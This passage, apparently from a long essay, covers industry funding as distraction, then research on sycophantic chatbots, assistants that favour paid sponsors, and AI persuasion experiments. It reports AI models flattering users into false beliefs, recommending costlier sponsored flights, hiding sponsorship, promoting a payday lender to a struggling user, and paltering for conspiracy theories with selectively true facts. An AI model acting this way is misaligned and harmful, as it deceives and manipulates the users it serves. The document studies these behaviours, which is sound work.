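In the model, the policy maker reasons correctly when she lowers her credence from 0.77 to 0.63. She had become more confident that drinks are harmful only because obesity had risen and something had to explain it. Once she has another explanation, her credence returns to just above its starting value of 0.6. The research can't lower it below 0.6 because it contains no evidence that drinks are harmless.

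The research also doesn't mislead her on average. (The figures in the rest of this subsection are illustrative, not from the paper.) Before the research, she should think there is a 52% chance that it will confirm inactivity as a cause, which would lower her credence in drinks to 0.63, and a 48% chance that it will rule inactivity out, which would raise her credence to 0.92. Weighted by those chances, the average is 0.77, which is her current credence.

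She can still end up further from the truth in a particular case. If drinks and inactivity both cause obesity, a credence of 0.63 that drinks are a cause is less accurate than one of 0.77. A policy maker who would tax soft drinks only if she were at least 70% sure they cause obesity would now decide against the tax. So O'Connor and Freeborn are right that even fully rational people can err in this situation, but the error comes from evidence she hasn't read, since she has reasoned correctly about the evidence she has.

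She needs direct evidence about drinks. Suppose she also reads studies whose results are ten times as probable if drinks cause obesity as if they don't. Her credence that they do would then be 0.94, compared with 0.97 if she had never heard about inactivity, so the distraction would hardly matter. Research on exercise therefore seems most likely to do harm when people know little about sugary drinks, or when it draws their attention away from the evidence on drinks. The model doesn't include attention, and O'Connor and Freeborn don't measure how Coca-Cola's campaign affected public opinion. They note that real people may be more vulnerable than rational ones, because repetition makes claims more believable even when people know the claims are false.

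A suspicious reader could also defend herself by asking why a soft drinks company is paying for research on exercise. If she thinks that drinks causing obesity would make the company twice as likely to fund this research, the funding is evidence against the drinks and brings her back to 0.77. But she can reason this way only if she knows who paid, and Coca-Cola was trying to keep its distance from the network.

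### Doubtful remedies and the costs of regulation

A company can also distract people with a supposed remedy for the harm. In O'Connor and Freeborn's example, a rise in tooth decay increases a person's credence that sugary drinks lead to tooth decay from 0.6 to 0.93. If she then comes to believe that there is an effective vaccine against tooth decay, her credence falls to 0.75, because the vaccine should have blocked much of the harm. When the model also includes another possible cause, believing in the remedy shifts blame onto that cause. Her credence in the industrial cause falls from 0.76 to 0.63, while her credence in the other cause rises from 0.54 to 0.77. More directly, someone who thinks a remedy works will see less reason to avoid the product or regulate it.

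O'Connor and Freeborn think this form of distraction usually requires false claims, because a company with a remedy that worked wouldn't need propaganda. Cigarette filters didn't prevent the harms of smoking, and the plastics industry made false claims about how well recycling worked.

Unproven remedies are harder to classify. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) describes Project 269, in which sugar and confectionery companies paid a British professor to work on a tooth decay vaccine and on enzymes that break up plaque. In earlier animal tests by a US government institute, the vaccine had failed in hamsters, but the enzymes had shown some promise in rodents. Paying for such research involves no false claim, but telling the public to expect a remedy soon would be misleading. O'Connor and Freeborn have a similar concern about carbon capture,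 which might one day greatly reduce the harm from fossil fuels.

When a company can't plausibly deny that a regulation would work, it can emphasise the regulation's drawbacks. Wind turbines kill birds, and scientists are concerned about the effects of offshore turbines on whales. American politicians backed by oil and gas interests have used such concerns to argue against wind power. Some of the claims are false or exaggerated, but the strategy doesn't require falsehood or exaggeration.

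Suppose someone gives wind power's climate benefit a value of 1 and its harm to birds a value of −1. She thinks the benefit is 80% likely and the harm 50% likely, so wind power has an expected value of 0.3. If she then learns that the harm is 90% likely, the expected value falls to −0.1, and she may turn against wind power.

This calculation, from a footnote by O'Connor and Freeborn, leaves out what happens to birds without wind power. They mention elsewhere that fossil fuels harm birds much more seriously. Even if harm to birds were only equally likely without the turbines, not building them would have an expected value of −0.9, and wind power would still be the better choice. So accurate facts about turbines and birds mislead people who don't also hear how the alternative affects birds.

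### Pooled research money and required context

O'Connor and Freeborn want to stop companies from choosing which scientists they fund. A public body could collect industry's money for a field of research and distribute it in the public interest, so that a company couldn't pay for a lot of work on one cause and none on another. They admit that this would be difficult to set up because industry is so involved in funding research, and that companies would try to influence the new body. They suggest that lotteries may help, because the body might otherwise reward scientists whose success came from industry money. They don't discuss the possibility that companies would contribute much less if they couldn't choose the research.

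Their other proposal is to make companies provide context when they publicise science. Coca-Cola could talk about inactivity only if it also mentioned the link between soda and diabetes. This would give people some of the direct evidence they lack, and it would work even when a company publicises research it didn't fund. But laws that protect free speech make it hard to regulate accurate statements, and somebody would have to decide what context is relevant. The soft drinks industry might demand in return that every health warning about soda mention exercise.

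O'Connor and Freeborn compare this context rule to the journalistic norm of balance. In the models of climate reporting, balance did harm because each side got equal space regardless of the evidence. The context rule could avoid this by requiring an accurate summary of the evidence on the company's own product.

Wood and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for conferences, modelled on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which calls for a ban on tobacco sponsorship. The Public Health Association of Australia already refuses sponsorship from companies whose products can harm public health. Such a ban would have stopped Coca-Cola from sponsoring the physical activity congresses, but not from funding the scientists who spoke there.

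Freeborn told Northeastern Global News that none of their proposals would fully solve the problem, because the research is often legitimate and many fields need industry's money. Rules for companies also can't help when no one is trying to distract the public. Scientists' values, journalists' incentives and social media algorithms all affect which causes people hear about, so people can underestimate a harm because they rarely read about it.

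## AI assistants that choose true facts to please or to sell

Many people now look for information by asking an AI assistant, a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce replies). The assistant can draw on far more material than its user could read, and any answer leaves most of it out. The assistant is therefore in much the same position as the propagandist in the tobacco model, even if nobody intends to mislead.

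### The assistant as a curator

In the tobacco model, hearing directly from k scientists gave a policy maker some protection. For a person who relies only on an assistant, k is zero, so she never learns what the assistant leaves out.

An assistant also reaches more people than a pamphlet. The tobacco committee sent one text to almost 200,000 readers, while more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. One change to the underlying model can alter the answers they all get. Unlike a pamphlet, the assistant can also give each person different facts.

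The tobacco companies wanted every reader to reach the same conclusion. Many AI assistants instead show sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. A sycophantic assistant will therefore support opposite claims for users who want opposite answers.

In the earlier tobacco example with 20 scientists, the studies that favour A contain 15.8 more failures than successes in an average round, and the studies that favour B contain 35.8 more successes than failures. A propagandist sends everybody the first set, while a flattering assistant sends the first set to users who doubt B and the second to users who favour it. If the assistant's users assume they are seeing a fair sample, one round lowers a credence in B of 0.25 to about 0.01 and raises a credence of 0.75 to more than 0.99. The propagandist would have moved both users towards A, but the assistant moves them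 in opposite directions, so one of them ends up with the right view.

This only extends the tobacco model by analogy. Two papers from 2026 model flattery directly.

### A chatbot that agrees with its user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) wrote *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to explain why some people become dangerously sure of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. One example they give is Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

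Their model covers only one part of this, a user's belief about a single yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Suppose they are. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in line with her credence. If her credence that vaccines are safe is 0.7, she says so 70% of the time and says the opposite 30% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
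3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial answer picks between the two at random. A flattering answer gives whatever will most increase the user's belief in the opinion she just stated, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the answer was impartial. Each fact multiplies her odds by 1.5 in the direction it points.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 100-round conversations with users who start out 50% sure of a falsehood. They varied the share of flattering answers from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points and ran 10,000 conversations at each level. They counted a spiral as "catastrophic" if the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood at any point, which takes 12 more facts for it than against it.

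Users almost never spiralled with an impartial chatbot. Spiralling became significantly more common when only 10% of answers were flattering, and half of the users spiralled when all answers were. If every answer is flattering, the answers contain no information about vaccines, so a user's final belief depends on chance and on the opinions she voices early on.

To test whether made-up facts, rather than flattery, caused the spirals, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, without regard to the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but significantly fewer at every level than the flattering chatbot did.

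### When the chatbot may state only truths

Chandra and colleagues then barred the chatbot from inventing anything. When it flatters the user, the chatbot now reports whichever of the two true facts better supports the user's opinion. If both facts count against that opinion, it still has to report one of them. This is selective sharing with two facts instead of 20 studies.

Spirals became less common but didn't disappear. When 10% of answers were flattering, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Because the paper gives most of its rates only in charts, the figures in the next table are calculated from the model's rules. They assume no limit on the length of the conversation, so rates over 100 rounds would be somewhat lower.

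| Share of flattering answers | Chance that the fact supports the falsehood, if the user has just voiced it | The same, if she has just voiced the truth | Chance that she ever becomes 99% sure of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Half | 52% | 28% | 6% |
| All | 64% | 16% | 15% |

The harm comes from feedback. A few facts that happen to support the false opinion make the user more likely to voice it, which makes the next fact more likely to support it too. With constant flattery, once her credence in the truth falls below about 0.29, the facts she sees favour the falsehood on average. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) develops the same idea mathematically and describes two stable beliefs, one of them delusional, between which a user may switch.

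Real assistants are hard to place in this table. Chandra and colleagues cite a study by Fanous and colleagues for a rough estimate that 50% to 70% of answers are sycophantic. That study mostly measured how often models gave way when a user disagreed with them on medical and mathematical questions. Models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. Neither figure measures how often an assistant picks the more welcome of two true facts.

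### When the user knows that it may flatter

The users so far assume that the chatbot picks its facts at random, so they show the same selection neglect as the policy makers in the tobacco model. The phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title better fits the next version of the model, where the user knows the chatbot's rule but not how often it flatters. She starts by treating every rate of flattery as equally likely, then updates her beliefs about that rate and the vaccine question together.

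A user who knows that a chatbot flatters her should give its agreement less weight than its disagreement. Suppose, in an example that is not from the paper, that she has just said vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot states only true facts but always picks one that supports her view if it has one. A supporting fact should then multiply her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.31 instead of 1.5, because the chatbot would usually have found one even if vaccines were safe. A contrary fact should multiply her odds that they are safe by 2.25, because the chatbot would give one only if both of its facts pointed that way.

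In the simulations, this knowledge greatly reduced the number of spirals. When the chatbot could invent facts, flattery still caused significantly more spirals than impartial answers did if it affected 10% to 50% of answers. Above 50%, the user soon noticed that the chatbot always agreed with her and stopped learning from it.

With a truth-only chatbot, the rate of spirals kept rising as flattery increased, and was significantly above the baseline once flattery reached 20%. The truthful flatterer was therefore more dangerous to informed users than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that its flattery is harder to detect, and the model's numbers support this explanation. If a user wrongly says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot supports her 40% of the time, a truth-only flatterer 64% of the time and an inventing one every time.

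But the effect on informed users has to be small. An informed user who starts at even odds has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood, averaged over the levels of flattery she considers possible. This follows from the same result that limits how far selected evidence can mislead a policy maker who understands the selection. Chandra and colleagues themselves describe some of the remaining increases as small, but they are concerned because 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is a fair point about scale, though we can't get the real percentage from the model. Its users start at even odds, whereas few people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that they live in a false universe, and Chandra and colleagues found that spirals are rarer when users start out more confident of the truth.

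### More certain but no closer to the truth

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model an assistant that takes no account of the truth at all. The user has several hypotheses about how something works. She picks one, h*, with a probability equal to her credence in it, and tells the assistant. The assistant replies with an example, d, of the kind that would be typical if h* were true. She takes the example as evidence from the world and updates:

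new credence in h ∝ p(d | h) × old credence in h

Batista and Griffiths prove that the average credence across many such users never changes. The examples turn up exactly as often as the users expected, so they give no information about which theory is true. But each user keeps getting examples that fit what she said, and grows more confident. If a thousand users all start with a credence of 0.6 in one theory and 0.4 in its only rival, about 600 will end up nearly certain of the first and about 400 of the second, whichever is true.

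Batista and Griffiths tested this prediction with 557 people and a guessing game based on a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Most people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it, then received a new sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1 and guessed and rated again. In the first three conditions below, every new sequence satisfied the true rule, so the chatbot could mislead only through its choice of examples.

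| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The most striking result is in the last row, where the unmodified chatbot behaved much like one told to confirm people's guesses. In a fifth condition, the chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of them found the rule. So the choice of examples may matter more than the flattering tone.

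Some of the comparisons are weak. Discovery rates did not differ significantly between participants shown sequences that fit their guess and those shown sequences that contradicted it. In the random condition, 16.1% of participants left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming condition. Participants also saw only two new sequences before their last guess, and they had nothing at stake in the game.

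### Do flattering assistants make decisions worse?

The largest experiment on this question suggests the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and which public policies to support. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then decided without help, after chatting with an ordinary AI chatbot, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

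The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought participants with opposite leanings closer together, by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

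The more sycophantic chatbot brought people's views together less than the ordinary one did, although it didn't leave them further apart than no chat did. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the ordinary chatbot's useful information outweighed its bias. This seems plausible, since people have usually already thought of the arguments for their own side and may learn more from one good argument against it.

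Chandra's truth-only model allows both results. When a user thinks both answers are equally likely, the next fact points to the truth 60% of the time, however much the chatbot flatters. Even under constant flattery, about 85% of users never spiral. So flattering advice can help most people while badly misleading a few. An experiment that averages over short chats would detect the benefit but would probably miss a rare harm that takes dozens of rounds to develop.

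Researchers also disagree about whether competition will make assistants more flattering. Batista and Griffiths cite a finding by Rathje and colleagues that users rated sycophantic replies more highly and were keener to use them again. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, so people may like flattery only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy.

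### AI systems inside the scientific community

Other researchers are adding AI to the network itself. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) looks for tipping points in AI sycophancy across a network. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) uses language models as the learners. It gives them and simple Bayesian agents the same search problem to test whether the shape of a network affects how well a group of language models performs, which nobody had tested before.

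*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) also simulates scientists to study what happens when AI guides research. Each scientist has a research strategy made up of several decisions whose payoffs depend on one another. The scientists are randomly linked and sometimes copy their most successful neighbour if doing so would improve their own results.

The worry about monoculture resembles Zollman's worry about dense networks. If every scientist asked the same assistant what the evidence showed, a sparse network might behave like a dense one, because the same summary would reach them all. A sycophantic assistant might instead encourage each scientist to persist with her own idea, which would preserve diversity, but perhaps for too long. Both effects are guesses based on models of human scientists.

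### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

An assistant that serves a sponsor is closer to the original propagandist, because it has a fixed target. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by the end of August they were bringing in $1 billion a year, on an annualized basis, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. By then, ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI.

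Before the launch, OpenAI said that clearly labeled ads would appear below ChatGPT's answers, only for adults on the free and cheapest plans, and not in conversations about health or politics (The Decoder, *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*). A custom language model uses several messages to infer what a user wants, runs an auction among advertisers and places the winning ad (Osmundson 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*).

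OpenAI still maintains that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. If so, the ads are like those beside a newspaper article, and the answer above them is not propaganda. The experiments that follow test a different arrangement, in which the company running an assistant tells the model to favour a sponsor. They are not evidence that ChatGPT works this way.

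### Models with instructions to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt, background instructions that the user doesn't see, encouraged each model to favour certain airlines but didn't require it to. In the basic test, the model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price.

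Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor.

In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. The models rarely lied about the sponsored alternative, but many omitted information. When Qwen 3 Next brought up the alternative, it sometimes concealed prices that would have made the sponsor look bad (24% or 29% of the time; the paper gives both figures). GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship in 89% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%. The test measured how often models misled by omission, but it used an invented booking service with a deliberate conflict of interest.

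In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten newer open models and two of the original models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. In a separate test, both OpenAI models promoted a payday lender to a user in financial trouble in all 200 trials.

They also found that such rates are easy to get wrong. In an early version of their analysis, models seemed to conceal sponsorship only 3% of the time, compared with about 96% in the original study. This happened because the language model that graded the answers had been reading the other models' private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, as well as the replies that users would see.

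### How much the steering affects people

Wu and Maier measured what models write but did not study how readers act on it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, using either a search page or a chatbot. The program randomly chose one in five of the books it showed to be "sponsored".

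| How the program promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| The same as the third row, but with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% |

Changing the order of the books made little difference. The chatbot's descriptions mattered much more, and they relied heavily on playing down the alternatives. The chatbot added caveats far more often to other books than to sponsored ones (a gap of 55 percentage points), and it often described the others only briefly and flatly. These two practices best predicted whether a participant chose a sponsored book. Fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books.

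That is close to misleading without lying, but the chatbot also embellished the sponsored books much more often, by 43 points, and embellishment can become falsehood. Salvi and colleagues didn't assign the habits at random, so the link between those habits and people's choices may not be causal. Sponsorship was random, so the sponsored books were no worse than the rest on average, and the experiment shows that a chatbot can steer people but not that it left them with a worse book.

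Only 22.3% of participants in the main persuasion condition reported noticing any bias. The sponsor labels barely reduced the effect, perhaps because they showed readers which book had a sponsor but not what the chatbot had left out about the others.

Maier and colleagues had more success when the user asked for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, which recovers the missing information. The open models' rate of recommending the sponsored flight fell from 46.9% to 1.0%, and the two OpenAI models' rate fell from 53% to zero. A table works well for two flights because it will include both, but with a catalogue of 5,495 books, the assistant would still choose which ones to include.

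## AI chatbots told to persuade: what the experiments found

In addition to the experiments on sponsored books and flights, researchers have told chatbots to change people's minds about politics and conspiracy theories, then checked the accuracy of what the chatbots wrote. These experiments help separate the persuasive power of false claims from that of true facts chosen because they favour one side, which are all the propagandist in the tobacco model has.

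In most of the experiments, chatbots persuaded mainly by supplying many factual claims, and this seemed to work whether or not the claims were accurate. When a chatbot arguing for conspiracy theories was required to be accurate, its average effect fell by about two-thirds, but it still moved people towards the false belief.

### Persuasion by volume

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which ranged from small open models to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Researchers instructed each model to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition,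 their final agreement was 9.4 points higher than that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

Each chatbot followed one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Telling the chatbot to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting the issue in moral terms worked less well than the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the participant's personal details added less than half a point.

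Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. This link may not be causal, because strategies that produce more claims may also differ in other ways. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested the role of facts more directly, using chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories. A chatbot that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments lowered belief by only 3.8 points. A chatbot that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, but was not told to persuade, lowered it by 11.6 points, about as much as the ordinary persuasive version.

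Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, with skilled human persuaders. Most participants had several text conversations, each about one of ten British policies, without being told whether their partner was human. The table shows how far each kind of persuader shifted their views, compared with people who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

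| Persuader | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to the debaters' message length and speed | About 10 |
| AI without limits | About 13 |

Without limits, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Under the limits, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders.

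Chatbots may be making more claims per message as models improve. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt as the 2025 experiments, on some of the same issues, and found 2.0 claims per message, up from 0.7 in 2025. A newer model is the most obvious explanation, but the comparison was not controlled.

### What false claims add

A fact-checking model rated 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments as more accurate than inaccurate. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

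Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that falsehoods are a by-product rather than what persuades people. Once their 2025 analysis controlled for the total number of claims, chatbots that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information also did not make it more persuasive. This second result is weak evidence, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

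In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If a false claim persuades about as well as a true one, lying should help mainly when the persuader has no more true claims to make.

Older models could already mislead people on quiz questions that had a correct answer. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 were both better than human persuaders with a financial incentive at steering participants towards wrong answers. Only Claude was also better than the humans at steering participants towards right answers.

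Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for election candidates in three countries. Those that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai note in their commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that this happened even though the chatbots had explicit instructions to remain truthful. A fair test of persuasion with true facts therefore has to check whether the chatbot's claims are accurate.

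### A chatbot that had to be accurate

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether a chatbot can mislead people without lying. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. A chatbot was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

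The next table shows the results when the chatbot argued for the theory. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence in every experiment except the third, where they required accurate and truthful arguments.

| Experiment | Model | Average change in belief | Supporting claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
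| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| 4 | GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-4o lowered belief by 11 to 13 points in all three experiments when it argued against the conspiracy theory. The accuracy rule therefore made it less persuasive when arguing for conspiracy theories but had little effect when it argued against them.

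Part of the drop in the third experiment came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the chatbot failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing the other way. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to them, but their figures suggest a more even split. If those conversations are excluded, the average increase in belief works out at nearly 8 points, compared with about 12 without the rule. So slightly more than half of the drop came from weaker persuasion when the chatbot did argue for the theory.

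The chatbot still raised belief substantially, by nearly 8 points, even though its claims were mostly true. Costello and colleagues call the technique paltering, the use of truthful statements to create a false impression. A chatbot can stress suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put two true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion. The remaining false claims, about 6% of the total, may have contributed to the increase, but belief rose by 5.1 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

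The size of the drop is less certain than the table suggests. Costello and colleagues recruited separately for the second and third experiments, and participants in the third were about 11 years younger on average. The researchers had not registered the third experiment in advance, and they label its results exploratory. The chatbot may also have complied more often when the theory was easier to defend.

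The third experiment also suggests that persuasiveness depends on more than the number of claims. The average conversation contained 12.0 substantive claims, almost the same as the 12.6 in the second experiment, yet the chatbot was less persuasive. A likely reason is that the best true arguments for a false theory are weaker than the best invented ones. On a question such as whether to raise a tax, a chatbot can find plenty of strong, true arguments for either side, so an accuracy rule would probably reduce its persuasiveness less.

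Among the newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against conspiracy theories when instructed to promote them. The other three complied. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest effect, although the share of its claims that were false was about half that of Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't suggest that making more false claims makes a model more persuasive.

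### Measuring one-sidedness when every fact is true

A fact-checker who judges claims one at a time can't detect paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tests for it by giving 12 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek v4 and Llama 3.1, the same 160 scenarios. Each scenario describes someone facing a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, and supplies three facts in favour and three against, all true within the scenario.

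The model writes two summaries of the six facts. For the first, its instructions are neutral. For the second, they give it a role and an aim, such as encouraging people to buy. The score is the difference between the two. For the selection of facts, for example, each summary gets

(favourable facts included)/3 − (unfavourable facts included)/3

and the score is the second summary's value minus the first's.

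| What the test measures | Change across the 12 configurations |
|---|---|
| Selection: including more favourable facts than unfavourable ones | −0.004 to 0.031 |
| Emphasis: giving more of the text to favourable facts | −0.028 to 0.146 |
| Ordering: putting favourable facts first | 0.035 to 0.171 |
| Specificity: dropping numbers | −0.005 to 0.039 |
| Framing: wording the facts to suit the aim | 0.146 to 0.305 |

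The models rarely left facts out. Even the highest selection score amounts to a shift of about one fact in every 11 summaries. More often, the models moved favourable facts earlier or changed the wording, for example by describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900".

This contrasts with the flight-booking tests, in which models often concealed that an airline was a sponsor. The design of JANUS may explain some of the difference, because a short summary has room for all six facts. A chatbot answering a real question may have hundreds of facts to choose from and have to leave most out. JANUS scores only the text, so it doesn't measure how much a reordered or reworded summary would change a reader's mind.

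### Do people notice?

Participants were poor at spotting inaccurate claims. In the 2026 policy experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. In the first conspiracy experiment, people rated the chatbot about equally unbiased whether it had argued for or against the theory.

Experience with a chatbot doesn't much help people judge whether to trust it unless they learn the correct answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong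 assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. The doctors in Holman and Bruner's model could learn to ignore a biased company partly because they saw how their own patients did, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about immigration or a distant war gets no such feedback.

Warnings look more promising, provided they reveal the chatbot's purpose. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that AI-written policy messages moved readers by 9.7 points on average, and that telling readers an AI had written them made no significant difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, by contrast, found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports that a short warning helps. The warning told people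 that a language model may emphasise one side of an issue, and a more specific version added which side the chatbot had been instructed to support.

Enke's reminder about missing numbers also worked by drawing attention to the selection. But awareness gives only partial protection. Participants in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but it still changed their views.

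Suspicion can also weaken honest persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for views that academic economists share and was instructed not to fabricate evidence or deceive. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased.

### Small effects, fading effects and corrections

Some experiments found no special advantage for AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that, across three policy issues, a chatbot running Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about as persuasive as campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. A chatbot that needs a whole conversation to match a short video may not be much use to a campaign, though newer models might do better.

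The effects also fade. One month after the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the 2026 experiments, 2,782 people rated the same policies again 5 to 10 months later. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

Changes in behaviour may not last any longer. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

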